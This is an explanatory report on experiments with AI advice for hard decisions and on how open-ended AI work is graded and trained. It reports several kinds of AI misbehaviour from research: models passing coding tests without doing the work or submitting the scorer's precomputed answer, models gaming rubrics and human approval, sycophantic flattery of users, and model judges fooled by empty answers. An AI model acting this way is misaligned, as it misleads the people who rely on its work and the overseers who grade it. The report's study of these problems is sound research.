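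Pupils checked the assistant's claims against the supplied sources about eight times each, and those who checked more improved more. Checking may have helped them, or diligent pupils may do more of everything. The number of messages pupils sent to the assistant predicted their gains almost as well as the number of checks did.

Gousopoulos expects that a chatbot that simply gave answers would have done harm, but no group used one, so the experiment can't show that asking questions works better than giving answers.

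The results could also have other explanations. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so if a class has about 25 pupils, each method had only about four classes, and one good teacher could account for part of the difference. In 1,890 before-and-after comparisons of a pupil's score on a step, no score fell, which is surprising because pupils have bad days and coders make mistakes. If the coders knew which worksheets came second, they might have expected to see progress.

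Still, the result fits the American study of disputed policies, in which groups argued better after their members reflected with a chatbot that asked questions.

### Consultants and Kenyan business owners

Two well-known field experiments gave people an assistant that answered freely. Both used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their results are not a guide to what current models can do.

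*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked on 18 tasks about developing and selling a new shoe. Of these, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher than those without it.

The researchers gave other consultants a task designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and only a careful reader of the notes would see that the spreadsheet was misleading. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Graders still tended to rate the AI users' recommendations more highly, so a client would have had little warning when one was wrong.

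This research only appeared in a journal in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). Experiments on AI advice often test models that few people still use by the time the results are published.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied decisions with real consequences. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, gave a random selection of them a GPT-4 business assistant, and tracked revenues and profits over five months.

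On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues attribute this to judgement, which the weaker owners needed to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. Lowering prices, for example, could ruin one shop even if it would rescue another.

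This is a problem for anyone who hopes advice can replace expertise. A mayor who knows the town's politics but no hydraulics may be good at judging the assistant's suggestions about residents but bad at judging those about drainage.

### Newer experiments with managers

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of advice on an open-ended problem. They asked 976 managers to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone, then revised it alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a purpose-built system in which three AI agents guided managers through a framework for testing business theories. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision, without knowing who had used AI.

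The table shows how much more each measure changed with AI than when managers revised their plans alone.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Managers' own estimate of that chance | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Managers' confidence in the plan (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

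GPT-4o improved the plans a little. Aristotle had no detectable effect on the experts' judgements of the plans, but the managers who used it became more optimistic about their plans. More structured advice may therefore persuade people without helping them.

Experienced managers wrote better plans with Aristotle without becoming overconfident. Highly educated participants, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without improving their plans. These subgroup comparisons are exploratory, and the experiment used only three of Aristotle's original ten agents. Nobody built the start-ups, so the experiment used experts' opinions of the plans as a proxy for success.

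In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) studied forecasts that could be checked against the actual outcome. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the price of Nvidia's shares, then either talked to colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Because the study used only one company's shares, the optimists' worse results may have been partly bad luck.

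*Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, reported better results. The researchers showed some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups shown these examples found 44% more uses for AI and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The experiment tested information about using AI, not AI's advice on a decision, but the strongest firms again gained disproportionately.

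The newer experiments are broadly consistent with the older ones. AI can improve open-ended work, strong performers often benefit more, and people can become more confident even when their answers don't improve. Today's models presumably give better advice than GPT-4o, but that won't necessarily make people better at spotting bad advice, and it may even give them less practice at it.

### Accepting answers that nobody can check

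In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of AI's answers "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, they gave more than 1,300 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes confidently wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those working without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

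People accepted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives the acceptance rate for faulty answers as 73% across all the trials.

This doesn't mean people should ignore AI. If the chatbot is right with probability $p$, consulting it changes average accuracy by $25p-15(1-p)$ points, assuming people rely on it equally whatever its record. This is positive when $p$ is above 37.5%, so even a mediocre chatbot would help on average with puzzles like these. But nobody can work out $p$ for advice about whether a town should break up a neighbourhood.

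In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which advisers to distrust. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser before answering again. In the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the adviser persuaded participants in the fifth.

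When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which adviser to trust. The helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, they didn't learn to distrust the unhelpful adviser, which persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

Participants generally trusted the AI from the start and stopped only when they saw its mistakes. In an experiment where advisers had been right on all or half of the earlier questions, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were better at resisting bad advice, as did Shaw and Nave.

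The mayor is like the participants who never saw the answers, because the town may not learn whether the wall holds until 2050. The town can get some feedback sooner by asking the assistant questions whose answers are already known, such as which streets flooded last winter. If the assistant does poorly, that is a good reason for caution. Doing well would support trust in its knowledge of the town, but would be little evidence of good judgement on moving people out.

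### Trusting advice less and trusting it better

A warning label can make people reject more advice without helping them tell which advice is bad. Suppose an assistant gives a mayor ten suggestions, two of them bad, and a warning leads the mayor to reject two at random. On average, the mayor will reject 1.6 good suggestions and 0.4 bad ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an online experiment that gave 400 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures. The experiment tested a permanent warning, highlights where the model was uncertain, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance on the AI in at least some versions. But people generally didn't become better at telling good advice from bad, and some grew more confident after relying on the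 AI when they shouldn't have.

Shaw and Nave had more success with feedback and incentives. When people earned money for correct answers and immediately learned whether each one was right, they were far more likely to overrule the chatbot's mistakes, though those mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

Explanations alone may not help people judge an AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large preregistered experiment in which they made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance fell when the AI cited sources or when an incorrect explanation contradicted itself. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

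The same paper cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about an answer help them notice flawed claims, which supports the kind of assistant Gousopoulos tested. Measures that slow people down can also reduce over-reliance, but users tend to rate them less favourably, so a company that designs its assistant to please users has a reason to leave them out.

Sources also offer limited help when advice depends on cause and effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that governments may adopt fluent policy proposals built on weak causal evidence, then base further measures on the same mistake. The assistant might correctly cite a report that towns with restored marshes suffer less flood damage. If those towns also have fewer houses near the shore, the marshes may not be the reason. Asking what else could explain the difference would help the mayor more than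 checking the citation.

### Agreeing with the user's framing

An assistant can also mislead people by agreeing with them, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. If a mayor asks for a speech in favour of the wall, the assistant should write one. But if the mayor asks whether the wall is the only responsible choice, the assistant should answer the question rather than write the same speech.

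Some agreement is appropriate, because advice on an ill-structured problem should depend on what the user values. If the mayor decides that keeping families in place matters more than the cost, the assistant has good reason to rank WALL higher. But the mayor's opinion should not change the assistant's estimate of sea-level rise or stop it from mentioning the families who want to leave.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eight language models' answers to requests for personal advice with answers from people. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of their answers, while people did so in 60%. In a later study of 11 models by the same group, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

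That study also included two experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who received flattering answers about a quarrel became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly and trusted them more. The disputes were personal, so the figures may not apply to public policy, but a mayor defending a favourite project may welcome support just as much.

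People's preference for agreement also affects how companies train their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks.

Flattery was also the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds, among those Jones and colleagues examined. It may not have caused the change, since advisers may have praised people who were already starting to agree.

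Suppose the assistant endorses 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. If the mayor thinks there's a 50% chance that the wall is a good plan, an endorsement should raise that only to about 54%. An objection should lower it to 20%, because the assistant objects to 20% of bad plans but only 5% of good ones. The mayor learns far more from the assistant's objections than from its praise. But if the mayor asks for objections, even the best plan will attract some, so their content matters more than the fact that the assistant raised them.

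Asking for honesty seems to do little. The most effective instruction Cheng and colleagues tried, a request for direct advice even if critical, improved the models' accuracy by only about 3%. Rephrasing the request as a question looks more promising. Magda Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and that sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

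The mayor could therefore ask "Should the town raise the wall?" without saying which answer they favour. They could also open two separate conversations with the same facts and values, supporting WALL in one and BUYOUT in the other. If the assistant praises whichever plan the mayor supports, its praise is not evidence for either plan.

### AI advice in government

Most official evaluations of AI in government cover office work, not advice on decisions. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences more closely. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no strong evidence that they had become more productive.

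Evaluators also observed a small number of tasks in that trial. As with the consultants, results varied by task. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Neither trial examined whether officials gave ministers better advice.

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month, partly because of a police intelligence report. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. In January 2026, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, having previously blamed a Google search, told members of parliament that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

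The AI's mistake was one of several in the report. The chief inspector of constabulary reviewed the case and found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the ban it wanted. Someone could have checked the match against a fixture list in a minute, but people are less likely to check a fact that suits them. Over-reliance on the AI and a fixed framing probably made each other worse here, even without flattery.

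*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), guidance for policymakers, recommends treating a model's output as unverified until someone checks it. It also recommends that policymakers choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately and stay able to do the work without AI. The advice is sensible, but no trial has shown how well officials follow it when they are short of time.

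There seems to be no official evaluation of AI advice in climate negotiations. A delegation of four can't attend every meeting, so it might gain more than a larger one would from an assistant that compares draft texts overnight. It would also have fewer people to notice if the assistant left out a clause.

### Who should decide what

Several researchers propose giving AI more or less authority depending on the problem. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026), Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues consider whether the situation is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goals are, and how limited the possible solutions are. Depending on the answers, the AI acts mostly alone, shares the work with a person, or helps only on request.

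Two decisions from manufacturing show how an AI system's role can depend on the kind of decision. Checking car parts for faulty paint is routine, has a clear goal and allows only two answers, so an AI system can do it alone. If a new kind of part arrives, a person starts checking the AI's decisions. Companies rarely choose a site for a new factory, and a mistake is expensive. The AI might screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning, but the managers would remain responsible for the choice.

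Pérez-Ortiz similarly argues that precautions should increase with how wicked the problem is and how much irreversible harm could follow. When only values are in dispute, the precautions are mapping the wider system and comparing options without fixed weights. When knowledge is lacking, the precaution is testing plans against many possible futures. When values are disputed and knowledge is lacking, people should also be able to monitor the AI system and revise it.

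The town could apply these ideas like this:

| Decision | Routine? | Clear goal? | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to run the drainage pumps | Yes | Yes | Usually small | AI, with an engineer reviewing the log |
| When to send a flood warning | Fairly | Yes | Lost lives if late, lost sleep if false | AI, with a duty officer able to cancel |
| How high to build an approved wall | No | Once the council sets an acceptable risk | High for decades | Engineers, using AI's calculations |
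| WALL, BUYOUT or STAGED | No | No | Partly permanent | The council, after hearing AI's options and objections |

Serious consequences alone don't settle who should decide. Lives depend on the flood warning, which seems to call for a human decision, but people could die while the system waits for the duty officer to wake up. It may be safer to let the system send the warning, as long as false alarms are rare enough that residents still respond.

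The experiments give these rules some indirect support. People in Jones and colleagues' study needed feedback before they could learn to distrust a bad adviser, and routine decisions produce that feedback. heise online's *AI as boss* describes an older experiment in which GPT-4o ran a simulated car company. The model beat 344 students and bank managers on many measures but handled unexpected events poorly, which is consistent with keeping people in charge of unfamiliar situations.

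The rules remain untested. Marx and colleagues offer two illustrations rather than an experiment, and most of the experiments on advice had much lower stakes than decisions about a neighbourhood. The rules also assume that a person with the final say will use it. An official who accepts four out of every five wrong answers, as people did in the puzzle experiments, provides little protection.

The mayor could write down a preferred option and the reasons for it before opening the assistant's report, then reply in writing to the report's most serious objection. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments persuaded people more than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answers. This only slightly supports forming a view first, because people can be confident without having thought carefully.

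People also need practice to take over when an AI system fails. Marx and colleagues suggest sometimes handing back work that the system could do. The town's engineers might run the pumps themselves one weekend a month, so that they know how to do it in a storm unlike any the system has handled.

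## Measuring and training AI on work with no answer key

A town that lets an AI system run its drainage pumps can check the log to see whether the water went down, but it can't judge a memo about moving its lowest streets that way. AI companies have this problem on a larger scale, because they need to score thousands of open-ended answers to compare their models and far more to train them.

An evaluator can ask experts which of two answers is better, mark an answer against a rubric, have another model do the marking, wait to see how things turn out, or check whether anyone used the work. Any of these can give bad work a high score.

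### Expert comparisons

For GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other professionals compared a model's work on each task with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

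Two human graders agreed about 71% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often correct for it with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that guessing would produce. If guessing produces 50% agreement, then 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

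Correcting for chance agreement matters most when graders reject nearly everything. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about 880 papers to two separate committees of specialists in the field. The committees agreed on 77% of the papers, but each rejected about half of those the other accepted, and the kappa was only about 0.35.

Experts can also mistake good presentation for good work. GDPval's graders tended to favour Claude for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy. In the experiment with consultants, graders rated the AI users' recommendations higher even on the task GPT-4 usually got wrong.

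Ordinary users may be easier to please. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to a public site where people choose between two anonymous answers. It ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked about thirtieth.

### A rubric for the town's memo

A rubric replaces one large judgement with many small ones. Graders should find it easier to agree on whether a memo gives the cost of each option than on whether the memo is good. HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

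Suppose an evaluator writes this rubric for the town and uses it to mark two memos:

| The memo... | Points | First memo | Second memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommends WALL, BUYOUT or STAGED | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| gives the cost of all three options | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| uses a low and a high estimate of sea-level rise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| states its assumptions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| describes how each group of residents would be affected | 2 | 0 | 2 |
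| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **5** |

The first memo recommends the wall. The second uses ten years of records to show that most of the town's floods came from rain backing up in the drains, which a higher wall would make worse. It tells the council to get a price for new pumps before choosing any of the three options.

The second memo could save the town more than $100 million, but it loses five points because the rubric's author had already defined the problem as a choice among three options. Two graders could agree on every line and still rank the memos in the wrong order. Adding a sentence that picks STAGED could gain the second memo three points without improving the advice.

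Research tests can have the same built-in limit. For instance, when Wen and colleagues tested agents on incomplete queries, an agent gained nothing by answering a better question than the one in the complete query.

The evaluator could add points for challenging the question, but a model trained on that rubric might learn to challenge even sensible questions. Judging whether each challenge was right would take the expertise that the rubric was meant to replace. An easier safeguard is to let graders read several memos before the rubric is final and flag any that seem to deserve a higher score than the rubric gives them.

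Rubric scores also have no fixed unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts measures of AI with the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Nobody has a scale like that for quality, so the council can't tell from scores of 8 and 5 how much better the first memo is supposed to be.

### Model judges

Because experts are slow and expensive, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Wen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the research agents' reports and check the citations in them. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched doctors' grading better than the average doctor did in five of seven subject areas. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

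An AI judge that usually agrees with people can still have particular weaknesses. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. But the AI judges they tested tended to favour whichever answer came first. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in different words, two of the three judges preferred the padded version more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4, the third, did so 9% of the time.

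Later judges were still easy to fool in some ways. Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models asked to check an answer against a reference sometimes accepted as correct a lone colon, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Other researchers have found that models tend to favour their own writing.

Evaluators can reduce these effects by showing each pair of answers in both orders, controlling for length and using a judge from a different company. These steps would not help the town if every judge gave higher scores to flood memos that recommend a flood defence.

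### Later outcomes and actual use

Judging an idea again after it has been carried out can correct a first impression. In an earlier study, reviewers had found research ideas from language models more novel than ideas from people. In a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from one of the two sources. Once the projects were finished, ratings of the models' ideas fell further than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, and the models' lead disappeared.

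One good outcome is weak evidence, though. If a bad flood plan fails 30% of the time and a good one 10%, a mayor who thought the plan had a 50% chance of being good should raise that estimate only to 56% after it succeeds. The mayor may also have to wait decades to find out whether it succeeded.

Counting results across a whole field makes luck less important. In *Q* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, taking January 2026 as a possible turning point. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but the rate of optimizations had not changed dramatically. The note dates from August, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It covers only published discoveries, and METR warns that the significance of a discovery is hard to assess.

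A quicker test is whether people used the work. A council can record how often it adopts the assistant's recommendations, and a software project can record how often it accepts an AI's code. But the puzzle experiments showed that people also use bad work, so a high rate of use may partly reflect persuasive writing.

### How scores become training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. On checkable tasks, a program can supply the reward, for example 1 if a mathematical answer matches the key or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the attempts, so companies can run a very large number of them.

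For other work, the reward often comes from human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score $r$ that fits those choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than B, this predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The score then serves as the reward for training.

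A rubric can also supply the reward in training. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, had a language model write a separate rubric for each medical question, using a good reference answer as a guide. A model judge scored each attempt against the rubric, and the total score became the reward. The resulting model scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall rating.

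Zenan Huang and colleagues trained a model with more than 10,000 rubrics, mostly for writing and other work in the humanities, and about 5,000 examples. It improved by 5.2 percentage points on tests of open-ended work. The gain is real but hard to interpret, because the tests also relied on rubrics or judges, and the model may have partly learned what scores well with such graders.

Training can make a model repeat an evaluator's narrow view of a problem. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose four memos to the town score 8, 6, 5 and 5, for an average of 6. If the memo recommending the wall scored 8 and the memo about the drains scored 5, training would make memos like the first more common and memos like the second rarer.

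DR Tulu, one of the research agents Wen and colleagues tested, had rubrics that changed during training. Its developers added criteria based on what the agent found in its searches and on differences between its answers, so a rubric could include something its author hadn't thought of. But Wen and colleagues note that developers usually train such agents on fully specified queries, and DR Tulu's scores still fell sharply when part of the query was missing.

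### Exploiting an imperfect reward

A reward that usually identifies better answers can stop doing so under heavy training. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by training models against an imperfect copy of a "true" reward. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the copy scored highest, the change in true quality roughly followed this formula:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

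Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Quality rises until $d$ reaches $\alpha/(2\beta)$, then falls, and is back where it started when $d$ reaches $\alpha/\beta$. The imperfect score keeps rising, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress.

The same thing can happen with human graders. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the models' answers. The models did not become more accurate, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

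Zenan Huang and colleagues found that models they trained with rubrics learned to game them by praising the user's question at the start or explaining how good the answer was at the end. They fixed this by adding a rubric that penalised it, but they could do so only because somebody had read the answers and noticed the trick.

In another 2025 paper, Junkai Zhang and colleagues argued that most of this damage comes from errors in ranking the best answers. A grader that can distinguish a poor memo from a decent one may be adequate early in training, when most memos are poor. Later, when nearly every memo is decent, what the model learns depends on distinctions the grader can't make. The researchers recommended refining rubrics by comparing excellent answers with each other.

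Even automated tests can grade work imperfectly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model training on coding tasks had found ways to pass tests without doing the work, such as ending the program before the tests ran. METR found this kind of cheating in 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, where the model could see how its work would be scored, and in under 1% of its attempts at another set. In one case, o3 found and submitted the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

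### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether training on checkable tasks makes models better at other work. They evaluated more than 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little gain in other areas. Such training therefore may not make up for the lack of a good reward for flood memos.

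The method of training seemed to matter. In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved the model's other skills, while imitating worked solutions often damaged them. But the other skills they measured included coding, science questions and following instructions, and most of these tasks have definite answers. The results therefore don't show that a model can tell when a council has asked the wrong question.

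More recent evidence comes from results that METR and OpenAI each published in November 2026, which let us compare successive models on both kinds of work. Neither set of results isolates the effect of training on mathematics or code.

### What METR and OpenAI found

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers time people on each task, run the model six times, check suspicious runs for cheating, and fit a curve, which one can write as

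$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in the November update that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

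METR also set tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at work that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

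The first four rows of this table come from METR's tests and the last two from OpenAI's records.

| Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|
| Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | Half succeed at up to 27 hours of human work |
| Coding and optimization, compared with skilled people | Models usually match or beat them |
| Designing a new test of AI | "Borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year ago |
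| Scoring philosophical arguments | Models do worse than people |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% completed without help |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% completed without help |

The result for designing tests is less clear because Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Both findings could be true if a test can be competently designed without anybody wanting to run it. The improvement over a year is still evidence that models are getting better at work that needs judgement, but METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish.

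In OpenAI's results, agents didn't always do better on work that was easier to check. They did worst on code that runs a model for users, although it can be tested for speed and correct output. They did best on monitoring training runs, which seems to require judgement about whether an odd pattern matters. Perhaps the monitoring tasks were shorter or more alike.

### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Freelancers had spent an average of 29 hours on each project. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

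The evaluators agreed on about 94% of verdicts, but they could have agreed that often by chance because nearly every project failed. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Still, the failures were often obvious, including corrupt files, missing parts and videos far shorter than the client had asked for.

On GDPval, published a month earlier, the best model matched or beat an expert nearly half the time. Both tests used real professional work, but GDPval's tasks took people about seven hours on average, came with detailed instructions and mostly called for documents, spreadsheets or slides, while many of the freelance projects needed specialised design software. When OpenAI removed some of the context from GDPval's instructions, GPT-5 did worse.

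Those agents are now more than a year old. If METR's horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since, they have grown about twelvefold, so the 2.5% should not be read as a limit on current systems. The contrast between the tests is less dated. A score for "professional work" still depends heavily on which work the tester chose and how fully someone had specified it.

### Passing the tests and being usable

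Software gives the clearest comparison between an automatic score and a user's verdict. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, counts a change as a success if it passes the project's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

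The maintainers also judged human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR's estimate of one half adjusts for this inconsistency. Without the human fixes as a comparison, the researchers would have attributed some of the maintainers' inconsistency to the agents.

Rejected work may still be valuable. In a smaller METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, and none of its work was ready to use. But a developer needed about 26 minutes to fix a version that passed, roughly a third of the time the whole task would take. A human programmer would also usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, which the agents in the larger study couldn't do.

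The mayor could apply the same measure to a memo by recording how long the staff spend correcting it before they would sign it. This would catch wrong figures and missing costs, but it would catch a wrong formulation of the problem only if someone on the staff noticed the drains.

### A gap in ability or a gap in measurement

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Differences in ability may not explain the whole gap.

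Part of the difference probably comes from how METR and OpenAI count hours. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own work well. In METR's original 2025 study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours might take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably not far below three hours, which is within the insider range.

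This doesn't prove that the gap is only one of measurement, since the 5-to-18 figure comes from a few problems in METR's own code. People's times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves.

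The gap in the study of maintainers is more purely a matter of measurement. The agents' code was the same under automatic tests and human review, so the lower score under human review shows that the tests overstated how usable the code was. By contrast, the difference between OpenAI's 79% and 25% more likely reflects ability, because the standard for both kinds of work was the same, completion without human help.

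Inconsistent graders can also hide real differences between models. If a grader picks the better of two memos 70% of the time, a model that always writes the better memo will win only 70% of comparisons, and a model that never does will still win 30%. Grading more memos makes the measured win rate more precise but doesn't remove this effect. To correct for it, researchers need better graders or an estimate of how often the graders are wrong.

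Spending is another measure of how useful agents are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. These users presumably find the agents useful, even though more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still need human help. But spending can overstate usefulness, because a researcher who doesn't pay the bill may keep an agent running on the chance that it finds something.

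To test the town's assistant, an evaluator could mix its memos with some by experienced planners and have the same graders score them all without knowing who wrote each one. If the planners' memos also scored 5 whenever they questioned the council's options, the rubric would be at fault. If the planners often noticed the drains and the assistant never did, the assistant would be missing something people can see.
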